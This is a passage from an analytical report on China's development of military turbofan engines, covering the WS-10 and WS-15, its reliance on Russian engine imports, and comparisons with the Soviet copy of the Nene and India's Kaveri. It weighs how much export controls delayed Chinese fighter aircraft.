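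The Spey case shows that documents, machines and samples are not enough without a long production run, in which workers make the same blade thousands of times and learn why some fail. Xi'an lacked such a run, though it had nearly everything that an export control could have withheld. Refusing to sell the licence in 1975 would therefore have delayed the WS-9 by much less than 30 years.

### The WS-10

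Deng Xiaoping, then China's leader, reportedly ordered the WS-10 in 1986 to match the Russian AL-31, the engine of the Su-27. A Jane's Defence Weekly article reposted on a forum (Weng, *OLD JANE'S ARTICLE ABOUT WS-10*) implies that work started around 1980, but it also cites a November 2005 Chinese government statement that the design had taken two decades. A start in the mid-1980s is more likely.

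Writers disagree about which foreign engine the WS-10 copies. Some trace it to the CFM56, a Franco-American airliner engine that China bought in 1982. The CFM56's compressor derives from that of the American B-1B bomber's engine. Holderness and colleagues trace the WS-10 to the Su-27, whose technology Chinese engineers reverse-engineered.

Judging by the order of events rather than a comparison of parts, the WS-10 owes something to both the CFM56 and the AL-31, at different stages. Weng credits the CFM56 and the WS-6 team's experience with supporting the early work. Chinese factories drew up the main blueprints for a demonstration core in 1992 and ran it that December. Beijing and Moscow signed their military cooperation agreement only that year, so the AL-31 could hardly have shaped that core. Russian experts and knowledge of the AL-31 drove the next stage, in which the Shenyang designers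 tested the engine on a Su-27. Early production engines also used Russian control systems.

An airliner engine that China bought openly may have helped it develop a fighter engine. But Salyut, a Russian engine maker, reportedly refused to sell the source code for the AL-31's control system, and Chinese engineers may have spent nearly 20 years writing their own.

The WS-10 programme went slowly. A testing accident delayed it in 1997. Engineers flew the engine on a Su-27 in 2001 and 2002. In July 2004 a bearing failed in flight, and the pilot returned on the other engine. Russian sources reported that year that the WS-10 was missing its thrust target, and in 2005 that parts of its compressor were too heavy. In November 2005 the engine passed its full life test, and the Chinese press announced that the design was final.

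The engine was still unreliable after it passed the life test. Weng correctly warned at the time of problems with production efficiency and quality control. In April 2009 Lin Zuoming, head of the state aircraft group AVIC, said publicly that the engine's quality was unsatisfactory. Western observers put its thrust at 25,000 to 28,000 pounds, against an advertised 27,000 to 31,000, and found that it built up thrust much more slowly than the AL-31. The reported need for an overhaul after 30 hours dates from about this time.

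The WS-10 entered regular use around 2010 on the twin-engine J-11B, the Chinese development of the Su-27. AVIC began a general drive to improve quality control in 2011. Chinese media counted 266 engines built for the J-11 family between 2010 and 2012. The air force waited until about 2020 to use the WS-10 in the J-10C, which has only one engine and so no backup if it fails. The decade between the two aircraft is perhaps the best public measure of how long the engine took to become reliable. In 2018 Chinese state media reported that new single-crystal blades had raised the engine's life from 800 to 1,500 hours.

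The J-16, a strike fighter, also flies on the WS-10. J-20s with the engine made their public debut at the 2021 Zhuhai air show, according to *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A* (Li, 2026), though The Washington Times dates the debut to the show a year later. Chinese commentators said in 2021 that China no longer depended on imported engines, according to The China Project's *China’s real but gradual progress in developing its own jet engines*. In July 2024, however, Narayanan (2024) judged in *China thrusts forward on military aero-engine development* that China still relied heavily on Russian engines. Both statements can be true, because the commentators meant new aircraft and Narayanan meant the whole fleet. A J-20 with two Russian engines flew at an air show in Changchun in August 2022.

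### The WS-15

The WS-15 also dates from the 1990s, though sources differ on whether from early or late in the decade. Its designers wanted it to give the J-20 enough thrust to "supercruise", or fly faster than sound without the afterburner, which drains the tanks quickly by burning extra fuel in the exhaust. The engine would also supply more electricity and cooling for the aircraft's sensors.

The WS-15 ran successfully on a test stand in 2005, and by 2009 a prototype had reportedly reached 36,000 pounds of thrust, short of the eventual goal of 40,000. The test-stand explosion that Gillis reported happened between 2009 and 2022. The engine also failed trials in 2019, after which the J-20's makers chose an improved WS-10, the WS-10C, as the interim engine. Liu Daxiang, a Chinese engine specialist, said that the WS-15 first flew on a J-20 in 2022.

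In March 2023 an executive of China's state engine group said it had "overcome all technical bottlenecks" and now needed a smoother supply chain, according to Aviation Week's *China Seeks Superalloys, Supply Chain Boost For Military Engines*. He also said serial production had begun. In June 2023 a prototype of the upgraded J-20A reportedly flew with two WS-15s, but some prototypes photographed in 2024 still appeared to have WS-10-series engines (Newdick, 2026, *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*).

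The WS-15's gain in thrust over the WS-10 is uncertain. Newdick puts the strongest versions of the WS-10 at 32,000 to 35,000 pounds. The WS-15 prototype's 36,000 pounds would be 3 to 13 percent more, and the goal of 40,000 pounds would be 14 to 25 percent more. The 35,000 figure comes from a 2009 description of a test version, so the true gain is probably nearer the larger percentages, provided the production WS-15 meets its goal.

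On 4 December 2026, J-20As flew at the rehearsal for the Zhuhai show. Newdick reported that the two he could identify, both from an operational air force brigade, had the exhaust nozzles of WS-10-series engines. He wrote that it was unclear how many J-20As had the WS-15, or to what extent, if any, the engine had entered service.

The next day, however, the military commentator Zhang Xuefeng said in *飞行员：歼-20A坐进去就不想下来 涡扇-15强劲推力揭秘* (2026), on the portal china.com, that the J-20A has changed to the WS-15 and can now truly supercruise. The article presents the engines as the most striking change in the aircraft at the rehearsal. It is probably wrong about those two aircraft, because photographs of their nozzles are better evidence than a general statement about the type. Zhang could still be right that other J-20As have the new engine.

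State media have been more careful. Li reported on 1 November that the commentator Wang Mingliang had praised the J-20's "domestically developed engines" on state television for their thrust and for sustained supersonic cruise, without naming the WS-15. The same wording appeared later that month in *China's J-20A stealth fighter to make first airshow performance* (Li, 2026). It could describe either the WS-10 or the WS-15, but Wang was discussing the version of the J-20 that appeared in 2021, which had the WS-10. If that aircraft can already supercruise, China needs the WS-15 less urgently than the engine's reputation suggests.

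Newdick suggests that the aircraft at Zhuhai may have had older engines because the WS-15 still has problems or because the air force finds the latest WS-10 good enough. The visible evidence does not show which explanation is right. In either case, the WS-15 was not on front-line aircraft at China's main air show three and a half years after Chinese officials declared it ready for mass production in 2023.

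### Money and organisation

Cheung and colleagues blame China's slow progress before 2000 mainly on a lack of high-level support. In the 1960s and 1970s the leadership put nuclear weapons, missiles and space first, and the Cultural Revolution disrupted the factories. Military budgets fell sharply in the 1980s. Repeated reorganisation then turned the aviation ministry into a state corporation with less influence over those who set priorities. As late as 2010 the Chinese Academy of Engineering had only five specialists in aircraft engines, most of them retired.

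The government responded with the "Two Engines" programme, named after aircraft engines and gas turbines. The State Council, China's cabinet, launched it in 2013 and made it a national priority in the 2016–2020 five-year plan. Its budget was reportedly 100 billion yuan, about $15 billion at the time, though some of that went to turbines for ships and power stations. In August 2016 the government moved AVIC's engine factories and institutes into a new group, the Aero Engine Corporation of China (AECC). AECC had $7.5 billion in capital, according to Shephard Media's *China moves to master aero engines*, and 27 units, according to Narayanan.

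Narayanan calls the programme the bedrock of recent progress and credits a shift from copying to independent research. The timing only partly supports this, because the WS-10 was already powering the J-11B by 2016, and the Gillis' estimate of $22 billion for 2010 to 2015 suggests that heavy spending began earlier. The reorganisation probably mattered too, because the engine makers no longer had to compete with aircraft programmes inside one company.

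China did not try as hard as it could to develop fighter engines before 2000, so its slow progress until then was due to neglect as well as technical difficulty. An adversary starting today with China's present budget and engineers would probably take less time.

### What spying added, and what China still imports

American prosecutors have documented two approaches to stealing engine technology. Xiaoqing Zheng, a GE engineer, conspired to steal trade secrets on turbine seals, which stop hot gas leaking around the blades. A court convicted him in 2022 and sentenced him to two years in prison. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, tried to get experts at Western aerospace companies to supply manufacturing data and talk to Chinese engineers. His attempts to arrange these talks suggest that Chinese officials knew they needed more than documents.

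Holderness and colleagues find that China has not turned stolen information into engines of its own. They quote David Markov of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US government-funded research centre, who blames a shortage of the know-how that comes from apprenticeships and decades of specialised work. This is consistent with China's experience with the Spey, where legal access to the same kind of information was not enough either. But outsiders would be unlikely to detect a theft that had saved Chinese engineers two years on one component, so the evidence against a large shortcut is stronger than the evidence against a small one.

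China still depends on foreign suppliers one step further back in the supply chain, for the milling machines that make complex engine parts. These machines move the cutter or the workpiece along five or seven axes at once to cut curved surfaces such as compressor blades. According to Holderness and colleagues, Chinese aerospace firms still imported the most complex of them from Germany, Japan, Italy and probably South Korea. An engine can therefore consist entirely of Chinese parts and still depend on foreign machines. The suppliers could in principle have stopped selling, but this would have affected Chinese engine makers only gradually, as machines wore out and spare parts ran short.

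### How far behind

Around the start of 2023, Holderness and colleagues estimated that Chinese engines had historically lagged Western ones by roughly 30 years and lasted at best a quarter as long. In September 2025 Steve Russell, who runs GE Aerospace's advanced projects unit, said the Chinese "are catching up" but American engines were still about ten times more reliable. He suggested that Chinese engines run for hundreds of hours before an overhaul and American ones for thousands, FlightGlobal reported.

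Russell's ratio looks worse for China than the CSIS quarter, although he was speaking more than two years later and describing progress. The two probably measure different things. An engine can go through several overhauls before retirement, so its total life can be longer than the hours between overhauls. If the Chinese claim of 1,500 hours is a total life, it would be a quarter of the life of a Western engine that lasted 6,000 hours. Russell also had a commercial interest. His company is developing a new engine with Air Force money, and he was speaking at an institute that argues for more spending on American propulsion. Chinese progress and an American lead worth protecting are both arguments for that spending. Narayanan, who had no such contract at stake, reached a similar view in 2024, that the gap had begun to narrow and that reliability was the main obstacle.

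The 30-year lag is an average across very different engines. It can be checked by comparing when each Chinese engine and its closest foreign counterpart entered service. Britain's Spey-powered Phantoms entered service in the late 1960s, and the Chinese-made WS-9 followed in the 2000s, 35 to 40 years later. The Su-27 entered Soviet service in 1985, and the J-11B began flying regularly on the WS-10 around 2010, about 25 years later. The F-22, whose engine the WS-15 is meant to match, entered service in 2005, so that lag is already 21 years and will grow until J-20 units demonstrably fly with the new engine.

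By that count China has been gaining slowly, but the count ignores durability, where the lag is larger and the data are poorer. Most American fighters today use engines designed during the Cold War, so a Chinese pilot in 2026 faces opponents whose engines are often no newer in design than the WS-10. He would notice the lag in durability mainly because more of his squadron's aircraft would be waiting for an engine.

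### Five dates for four engines

| | WS-6 | WS-9 (Spey) | WS-10 | WS-15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1964 | 1975 (licence) | Mid-1980s | 1990s |
| First working prototype | 1968 | 1979 | 1992 (core only) | 2005 |
| First use in service | Never | About 2004, reportedly | About 2010 | Unconfirmed in December 2026 |
| Volume production | Never | Late 2000s; 2013 in Holderness and colleagues | 2010–12 | 2023 by Chinese claims; unconfirmed |
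| End of imports | Never | Last large purchase in 2001 | New fighters by about 2022; older ones still used Russian engines in 2024 | No foreign equivalent on sale |
| Equality with the best foreign engine | Never | Never; a 1960s design | Near the AL-31, short of Western engines in life | Claimed for thrust; life unknown |

The WS-9 took about 30 years to go from first prototype to volume production, and the WS-10 took just under 20. The WS-15 also took just under 20, if the Chinese claims are true. In every programme, engines ran on a test stand early, but making them durable and producing them in volume took much longer.

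But the dates in the table can't show how much sooner China would have had these engines with open supply. Only the WS-9 had a foreign supplier willing to teach China how to make it, and Chinese decisions wasted much of that programme's time. Russian engine sales may have both helped and delayed the WS-10, which took 25 years, by giving its designers an engine to study while removing the air force's urgent need for a Chinese one.

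The dates also vary in reliability. Many come from photographs, state media and anonymous Russian sources, and China publishes no failure rates. Chinese officials have reason to announce success early, while foreign competitors hear about accidents more easily than about quiet improvements. The dates don't show what the air force could fly in the meantime. For most of the years in which the WS-10 was failing its tests or wearing out after 30 hours, Chinese pilots were flying modern fighters with Russian engines.

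## How far the missing engine held back China's aircraft

Those engines came from Russia. Moscow had ended nearly all arms sales to China after the two governments fell out in 1960 and resumed them only in 1989, as Hart, Lin and colleagues recount in *How Deep Are China-Russia Military Ties?*. The same year, Western governments imposed an arms embargo after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June. Beijing ordered its first Su-27s before the Soviet Union collapsed, and signed its wider military agreement with Russia in 1992.

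### Why Russia kept selling

Political reconciliation made China's first orders possible, and later orders were large because Russia needed money. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute whose database is the usual source on the arms trade, estimates that Soviet military spending was almost $350 billion in 1988 and Russian spending was $19 billion in 1998. Russian arms factories had lost most of their home market and several foreign customers, while China needed many weapons and could pay cash. China received 34 to 60 percent of Russia's major weapons exports each year between 1999 and 2006.

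Some Russians objected that their country was arming a possible enemy, and that the Chinese would copy whatever they received. They were right about the copying. In 2019 Rostec, the Russian state arms group, complained of 500 cases of unauthorised copying in 17 years, and said China had copied engines and Sukhoi aircraft.

These worries affected sales of complete weapons more than sales of engines. Russia and China signed no major new arms contract from 2006 to 2014, according to CSIS's *The Changing Nature and Implications of Russian Military Transfers to China*. Engines, components and a few helicopters kept the trade at just over $600 million a year. Engines were safer to sell to China because they were so hard to copy. Even Shenyang's unlicensed versions of the Su-27 brought Russia business, since some of the J-11 fleet needed Russian engines.

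Russia also tried to limit its losses by selling its second-best systems and asking for bigger orders. SLDinfo's *The PRC Acquires an Advanced Russian Fighter* (2017) reports that officials held out for an order of the newer Su-35 fighter large enough to make money even if China copied it. They settled for 24 aircraft in 2015. CSIS attributes most of Russia's concessions to its isolation after it seized Crimea in 2014, but the Carnegie Endowment (2016) notes that the talks began before 2014 and had settled most disputes by then. Russian officials also feared that their aircraft would lose value if they waited, because China would soon build an equivalent.

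### What China bought

ATO.ru's *Russia's risks in aerospace cooperation with China* counts 281 Su-27-family fighters: 76 Su-27s, 100 Su-30s (a two-seat strike version) and 105 kits for assembly in Shenyang. Chinese factories then began building more of the aircraft themselves, and orders shifted to engines. The AL-31FN in the table is the Su-27's engine adapted for the single-engine J-10, and the D-30KP-2 is an older engine for large aircraft.

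| Year of contract | Engines | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 54 AL-31FN | J-10 |
| 2007 | 100 AL-31FN | J-10 |
| 2009 | 122 AL-31FN | J-10 |
| 2011 | 123 AL-31FN | J-10 |
| 2011 | 150 AL-31F | Su-27 and J-11 |
| 2011 | 186 D-30KP-2 | Il-76 and Y-20 transports, H-6 bomber |
| About 2012 | 140 AL-31s with more thrust | J-10 |

The J-10 figures up to 2011 come from Russian Aviation's *China has acquired Russian engines to the amount of $500 million* (2011), and the rest from a later report by the same outlet. China signed for 459 engines in 2011 alone, although deliveries took longer. Only 13 of that year's 123 J-10 engines were due by December, and the other 110 by the end of 2013.

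Annual delivery figures are less complete. Holderness and colleagues cite SIPRI data showing four AL-31Fs delivered in 2001 and 45 a year by 2011. Exovera's *China's Continuing Dependence on Russian military Jet Engines* (2025) lists 463 D-30KP-2 deliveries between 2009 and 2020. Salut, the Moscow factory that made most of China's AL-31s, put its total for China at nearly 1,000 engines by October 2011, according to AIN's *Big New Chinese Order for Russian Fighter Engines* (2011).

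Hart and colleagues found that turbofans made up over 37 percent of China's arms imports between 2016 and 2025, and that Russia supplied 88 percent of them. These purchases have now nearly ended. China's arms imports fell 72 percent in five years, according to SIPRI figures reported by The Korea Times (2026). By 2025 only one engine order was still being delivered, for D-30s that China had ordered ten years earlier.

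By early 2019 China had built a large modern air force, but over half of its modern fighters depended on Russian engines. *Russian and Chinese Combat Air Trends*, Bronk's analysis for the British defence institute RUSI, lists about 2,030 Chinese combat aircraft at that time. Some 1,140 were modern fighters, from the J-10 and Su-27 families to the J-20, and at least 600 of those were of types that still used Russian engines. Adding the 105 licence-built J-11s brings the Russian-engined share to about 35 percent of the whole force. This fits an analyst's estimate of "up to 40 percent" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Dependence on Russian Aircraft Engines Could Prompt China to 'Fix Their … Problem'*, from May 2022.

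### The gap for each aircraft

The table shows the year each aircraft entered Chinese service and the year a Chinese engine replaced the imported one. The last column gives an estimate of how much sooner the aircraft would have entered service if China could have bought suitable engines freely from the start.

| Aircraft | In service | Engine then | Chinese engine in service | Gap | Estimated capability delay |
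|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su-27 and J-11 | 1991 | AL-31F | About 2010 (WS-10) | 19 years | Up to 6 years, before 1991 |
| J-10 | 2004 | AL-31FN | About 2020 (WS-10) | 16 years | 0–3 years |
| J-15 (carrier fighter) | About 2013 | AL-31F | 2024–26 (WS-10) | 11–13 years | About 0 |
| J-16 | 2015 | WS-10 | 2015 | None | About 0 |
| Y-20 (transport) | 2016 | D-30KP-2 | About 2023 (WS-20) | 7 years | About 0 |
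| J-20 | Late 2016 | AL-31 type | 2020–21 (WS-10C) | 4–5 years | 0–1 year for the first aircraft |

The dates are approximate. Bronk puts the J-20's official entry into service in 2018, while Newdick (2026), in *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?*, puts it in late 2016. Bronk reports that a J-20 version with the WS-10C entered production in 2020, and Yeo (2021), in *China preps rollout of a new carrier-based fighter jet*, reported J-20s with Chinese engines at the Zhuhai show in September 2021. The J-15 changed engines most recently. The version with WS-10s was still a test aircraft at the 2024 show, and one from an operational unit appeared in December 2026, according to 蕃新聞's *編號「040081」殲-15T現身珠海 陸自產「海太行」發動機曝光* (2026). Its factory number suggests that China has built about 81.

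The estimated delays are judgements based on a few facts about each aircraft. The Soviet air force received the Su-27 in 1985, so China lost at most six years by having to wait for Moscow. Little of that delay is due to the West's embargo, because Western governments had not been selling China modern fighters before 1989 either.

The J-10's designers chose the WS-10 engine in 1983 but had to adapt the aircraft to a Russian engine instead, which may have delayed it by a year or more. The engine was only one cause of the J-10's long development, because funding was also short in the late 1980s and about 60 percent of the aircraft needed new technology. According to FlightGlobal's *Rosoboronexport brokers $300 million deal for Beijing's new indigenous fighter*, Chinese officials in the mid-2000s still hoped to fly a J-10 with the WS-10 within the year. If the air force had waited for that version,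 it would have had no J-10s until about 2020.

The J-15 entered service at about the same time as China's first aircraft carrier, so an earlier J-15 would have had no carrier to fly from. China SignPost (2011) judged that engine trouble had probably slowed both the J-15 and the J-20. But the J-20 entered service less than six years after its first flight, which is quick for a stealth fighter, so any delay to the first J-20s was short.

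The gaps are much longer than the delays because Russia sold China engines in the meantime. If nobody had sold China an engine, the gap is roughly the longest each aircraft would have waited. The wait would probably have been shorter, because the air force would have spent more on the WS-10 and accepted a worse version of it.

An export control by one group of states does not create a chokepoint if another supplier is willing to sell, just as a ban on selling advanced chips is weakened if the buyer can smuggle or rent them. The Western embargo blocked Western engines for decades but barely delayed China's fighters. China also had a third supplier in Ukraine. When Russia refused to sell it the Su-33, a carrier version of the Su-27, China bought a prototype, the T-10K, from Ukraine and developed the J-15 from it, according to Lenta.ru's *Стремление Китая отказаться от российских АЛ-31Ф оценили*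 (2026). The Soviet government could have blocked sales from all its factories, but after 1991 no single government controlled them all.

### What the interim engines cost

China got its aircraft nearly on time, but some were less capable than their designers intended, especially the J-20. Bronk judged the first batches "somewhat underpowered and likely unable to supercruise". The basic AL-31FN gives about 28,000 pounds of thrust, 30 percent less than the goal for the WS-15, though the J-20 probably had a more powerful version. Using the afterburner to stay supersonic also shortened the J-20's range. The Russian engines lacked the serrated nozzles that reduce radar reflections, so the aircraft was easier to detect from behind, above and below.

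How much the missing engine mattered depends on the mission. Bronk thought the early J-20 was a sensible compromise for fighting near China's coast, where it could hide among hundreds of other aircraft and threaten American tankers with long-range missiles. It would have been poorly suited to flying deep into defended airspace. For that mission, the delay is much longer than the table indicates. A J-20 with its intended engine is already ten years behind the first J-20, and it is still unclear whether any front-line unit has received one.

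The missing engine mainly limited the Y-20's payload. The Chinese WS-20 gives about 31,000 pounds of thrust, roughly a sixth more than the D-30KP-2, and burns less fuel because its larger fan moves more air. Thrust also limited the J-15. China's first two carriers have no catapults, so the fighter must take off from a ramp under its own power, and more thrust would let it carry more fuel and weapons.

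The early WS-10 needed overhauls far more often than Russia's AL-31F, so fitting Chinese engines sooner would have kept more aircraft on the ground. But the AL-31Fs wore out too, so China had to keep buying them for aircraft it already owned. AIN's *Chinese AL31F Orders Keep Russian Engine Maker Busy* (2012) reports that some new deliveries replaced engines at the end of their lives. The 150 AL-31Fs of 2011 were enough to refit 75 twin-engine fighters.

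China's dependence on Russian engines was a risk that never fully materialised. China SignPost listed Russia's reluctance to supply engines and its poor after-sales service among China's reasons for wanting its own. China also wanted to export aircraft without Russia's permission. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American analysts expected Russian factories to supply Russia's air force first and leave China short of parts. But Exovera found that D-30KP-2 shipments had, if anything, sped up, with consignments of ten arriving almost monthly from late 2021.

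By then Moscow had little leverage over China, which supplied more than 62 percent of Russia's imports of computer-controlled machine tools between 2023 and early 2024, according to Hart and colleagues. In December 2026, six years after J-10s with Chinese engines began to appear, Russia was still marketing an updated AL-31FN for the aircraft, as Lenta.ru's *Россия покажет обновленный АЛ-31ФН для китайского «Цзянь-10»* (2026) reported.

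### The J-20 fleet today

China had about 50 J-20s at the end of 2019. Newdick cites Andreas Rupprecht's estimate that the factory had delivered around 500 by mid-2026, to 14 front-line units and three training and test bases. The United States has 185 F-22s, 143 of them in combat units.

The figure of 500 may be somewhat high. In September 2025 Rupprecht identified what appeared to be the 300th aircraft, and RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats* put production at about 120 a year. Ten months at that rate would bring the total to about 400, but it could be higher because the 300th aircraft may have been several months old when he saw it. A range of 400 to 500 is safer. RUSI projects about 1,000 by 2030.

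Engines may have limited the number of J-20s China built more than they delayed the first one. The factory built about 20 a year in 2020, when the Chinese engine was just entering production, and about 120 a year by late 2025. Output of the J-16, which had Chinese engines from the beginning, rose much less steeply over the same period, from 40 to about 100 a year. Some of the difference must be due to the usual improvement in building a new and difficult design, and the air force may not have wanted many underpowered J-20s. If engines did hold back production, they delayed the large fleet by perhaps two or three years.

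### Whether imports slowed or taught

Chinese analysts quoted by Holderness and colleagues blamed the country's lag in engines on imitating foreign products instead of gradually building up its own knowledge. Imports may also have done harm by denying the WS-10's makers practice. Experience with the Spey showed that a factory learns through series production, and the J-10 needed many engines. Through 2011 China bought 399 Russian engines for it, while Shenyang built 266 WS-10s for the J-11 family between 2010 and 2012. If the J-10's orders had gone to the WS-10, its makers could have had more than twice the practice.

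But much of that practice would have taken place in a single-engine aircraft. Russian sales gave China a safer way to learn, because the Su-27 has two engines and its Chinese copy could fly with an unreliable WS-10 while engineers found the faults. Russia also agreed to let companies in Chengdu make spare parts for the AL-31, and Hart and colleagues credit the Su-27 kits with giving Chinese engineers manufacturing experience. David Markov of the Institute for Defense Analyses told Air & Space Forces Magazine that China had hired Russian specialists to work inside its factories, but that Russia had withheld its most advanced secrets. He believes China bought the Su-35 partly to study its engine.

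The stronger reason to doubt that imports did much harm is that China failed to put a turbofan of its own into service even from 1964 to 1990, when it couldn't buy foreign fighter engines in quantity. The government lacked the money and steady commitment to develop one. By the time it had both, it was importing hundreds of AL-31s while building the WS-10 in volume. Imports probably delayed the WS-10's use in the J-10 by a few years, but they gave the air force hundreds of J-10s it would not otherwise have had.

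### What delivery records leave out

Arms-trade data cover only the aircraft that China built or bought, so they omit any that it never designed because it lacked an engine. The J-9, which the government cancelled along with the WS-6 engine, is one of the few unbuilt aircraft known by name. With a reliable engine producing 40,000 pounds of thrust in 2010, China might have chosen a smaller, cheaper single-engine stealth fighter, as the United States did with the F-35. It might also have replaced the H-6, its only long-range bomber, which is derived from a 1950s Soviet design and still uses the D-30 engine. The lack of a suitable engine may be one reason it has not, but a new bomber also needs stealth shaping and a lot of money, and nobody outside the programme can say which has delayed it.

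Counts of aircraft are also a poor guide to how many could fly on a given day. SIPRI records deliveries, and analysts read factory numbers from photographs, but neither shows how many fighters were waiting for an overhauled engine. Sources can differ widely even on simple totals. The defence publisher Janes used satellite images to count about 195 J-20s in service in May 2024, fewer than the 200 that other analysts had inferred from factory numbers eighteen months earlier. If China's fighters spent much more time on the ground than their opponents', the missing engine held back the air force more than the dates of entry into service suggest.

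## Other countries and other turbines compared

China's slow progress on fighter engines could be due to how hard they are to build or to the country's upheavals, budget cuts and reorganisations. Other countries have also tried to build fighter engines, and China has developed turbines for ships, helicopters and airliners. Development times for these engines and turbines range from about two years to at least 40.

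### The Soviet copy of the Nene

The Nene, a British turbojet, was the most powerful jet engine of its time. Rolls-Royce designed it and had it running within six months in 1944. Britain came out of the war deep in debt, and Clement Attlee's government offered to sell air force planes to any country that could pay. In the spring of 1946 Moscow ordered 20 engines, some Nenes and some of the smaller Derwents, and threatened that Britain could lose the Soviet timber it needed if it refused, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*. The Air Ministry was not worried, because Rolls-Royce expected to stay several steps ahead of any customer. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, warned that the Soviets might be making copies in as little as three to five years.

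The Soviet Union needed about two years to copy the British Derwent and Nene jet engines. *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45* (Placha Hetman, 2020) dates the secret decision to copy them to 15 February 1947, five weeks before the first shipment left Britain. The Soviet Derwent first ran on 31 December that year and passed its official test of 100 hours' continuous running in September 1948. The Soviet Nene, called the RD-45, went into the MiG-15 fighter, which entered service in 1949. By 1950 Soviet factories were building more than 200 MiG-15s a month. Placha Hetman has the first Nenes reaching Murmansk in November 1947, but Smithsonian magazine's *The Jet that Shocked the West* has samples arriving in 1946, which would mean the copying took three years.

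The Soviets copied the engine quickly partly because it was simple. The gas reached the Derwent's turbine at 849°C, about 600 degrees below the melting point of nickel, so the blades did not need the elaborate cooling of a modern engine. Soviet engineers had also worked with captured German jets. Vladimir Klimov, who led the copying, spent two months in Britain, where his delegation toured Rolls-Royce and other factories. Spies also supplied documents.

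The metal was the hardest part to copy, as it later was for China. Soviet foundries lacked Nimonic 80, a creep-resistant British alloy, and their substitute stretched much faster. They rejected more than 30 percent of the blades they cast for the Derwent copy. The engine gave about a tenth less thrust than the original and rarely lasted the promised 100 hours between overhauls. The first Nene copies had the same problems. The Soviet air force took the engines anyway, and the factories improved as they built them. By March 1949 a Derwent copy took 4,700 hours of labour, down from 20,000 in 1947. Xi'an never had a comparable production run with the Spey. In 1951 General Hoyt Vandenberg of the US Air Force told a secret Senate hearing that the Soviet version of the Nene was better than any American jet engine.

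Placha Hetman reports a view common on English-language forums that, if Britain had refused to sell the Nene, the Soviets would have needed at least five years to develop an engine of its size. Counted from 1947, that means 1952 or later, a delay of at least three years. The delay could hardly have been much more than five years, because in May 1954 Soviet bombers flew over Red Square with home-designed engines that looked far more powerful than the Avon, the Rolls-Royce engine that Washington was then trying to keep out of Soviet hands.

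A delay of three to five years is short compared with the Chinese cases, but it can matter a great deal if a war happens during it. The Korean War lasted from 1950 to 1953, and from November 1951 the threat of Soviet MiG-15s confined American B-29 bombers to night raids. Without the British engine, the MiG-15 might have missed most of the war.

### India's Kaveri

India's defence research agency, DRDO, started developing the Kaveri turbofan in 1986, the year Deng reportedly ordered the WS-10. The WS-10 reached regular service after about 25 years, while the Kaveri has yet to power a fighter after 40.

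DRDO intended the Kaveri engine for the Tejas, a light single-engine fighter. In mid-2004 the engine failed a high-altitude test in Russia, which ruled it out for the first production aircraft, according to EurAsian Times' *India’s Indigenous Fighter Jet Engine Dream One Step Closer To Reality*. It first flew in November 2010, on a converted Il-76 transport. In testing it gave 49.2 kilonewtons (kN) of thrust without the afterburner, close to its target of 51 kN. With the afterburner it gave 70.4 kN against a target of 81, and it weighed 135 kg more than the limit of 1,100 kg, EurAsian Times reports. Both shortfalls reduced the engine's thrust relative to its weight, which is what matters in a fighter. The specified thrust was 7.5 times the specified weight, but the Kaveri's thrust was only 5.8 times its actual weight. Indian engineers had run nine complete engines and four cores for a total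 of 2,550 hours, about half the time GE spent testing the GE9X.

The version closest to use has no afterburner and would power the Ghatak, a planned stealth drone. In September 2026 it completed flight tests in Russia, mounted on an Il-76 in place of one of the aircraft's usual engines, according to Life.ru's *Индия успешно испытала в России двигатель для беспилотника Ghatak* (2026). It reached 48.5 kN of thrust, above the expected 46 kN, the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported. That is slightly less than the original engine's 49.2 kN, and the 46 kN target was lower than the one the engineers had missed years before.

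DRDO is still pursuing a fighter version, called Kaveri 2.0. A fighter needs roughly 80 to 85 kN of thrust, according to Airforce Technology's *India’s self-reliance campaign hinges on aircraft propulsion*. Airforce Technology reports that India's defence minister watched a Kaveri run at full afterburner in Bengaluru on 16 February 2026. The Week's *Kaveri engine 2.0 for mid-life upgrade of IAF fighter jets?* (2026) describes a new 90 kN core with a redesigned compressor and single-crystal blades, which DRDO would offer for mid-life fighter upgrades.

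India's Tejas fighter flies with an American engine, GE's F404, which India can buy freely but has still had to wait for. By early September 2026, GE had shipped ten engines for the current version of the fighter, the Mk1A, which was more than two years behind schedule, according to Rana (2026), in *GE ships three more F404 engines to HAL*. Hindustan Times' *GE Aerospace to deliver 5 more engines for LCA Mk-1A* (2026) reported on 1 December that another five, due by the end of the month, would bring the year's total to 20. Business Today's *Tejas Mk1A upgrade* (2026) attributes the late engines and stalled aircraft production to supply-chain bottlenecks. Late engines cannot be the only cause of the delay, because the aircraft's manufacturer had ten of them in September and had not yet handed over its first Mk1A.

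India is also turning to foreign partners for its next engines. It plans to build GE's F414 under licence for a larger Tejas. Hindustan Times' *India closes in on its first homegrown fighter jet engine* (2026) reports that a joint project with the French engine maker Safran, for India's planned stealth fighter, now has specific timelines.

Anil Chopra, a retired Indian air marshal, attributes China's lead over India to money, persistence and tolerance of failure in *Why China Pulled Ahead of India in Fighter Jet Engine Race*. By his figures, China has spent $42 billion on aircraft engines since 1986 and India $239 million on the Kaveri. The Chinese figure covers an entire industry and the Indian one a single project, but if only a tenth of the Chinese money had gone to the WS-10, that would still be nearly 18 times what India spent.

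Chopra also argues that China was willing to fly bad engines and keep improving them, whereas India wanted high performance too soon. The Chinese military logged nearly 20,000 faults in the WS-10's first three years. He may understate how much China's choice of aircraft helped. The WS-10's makers could learn in service more safely because the J-11 has two engines, whereas India's Tejas has only one. China also hired Russian and Ukrainian designers after the Soviet collapse, while India, according to Chopra, turned down similar offers on ethical grounds.

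After India's nuclear tests in 1998, foreign sanctions restricted its access to engine technology. But the Kaveri programme was already 12 years old by then, and Russia went on testing Indian engines. The sanctions probably added some years to the Kaveri's delay, though far fewer than 40.

### Ships and helicopters

Holderness and colleagues write that China succeeded faster with turbines for ships, which use similar but less complex technology and "seem to have taken closer to 15 years". They give no dates. Their preceding sentence concerns how far Chinese jet engines lag behind Western ones, so the 15 years may be a lag rather than a development time.

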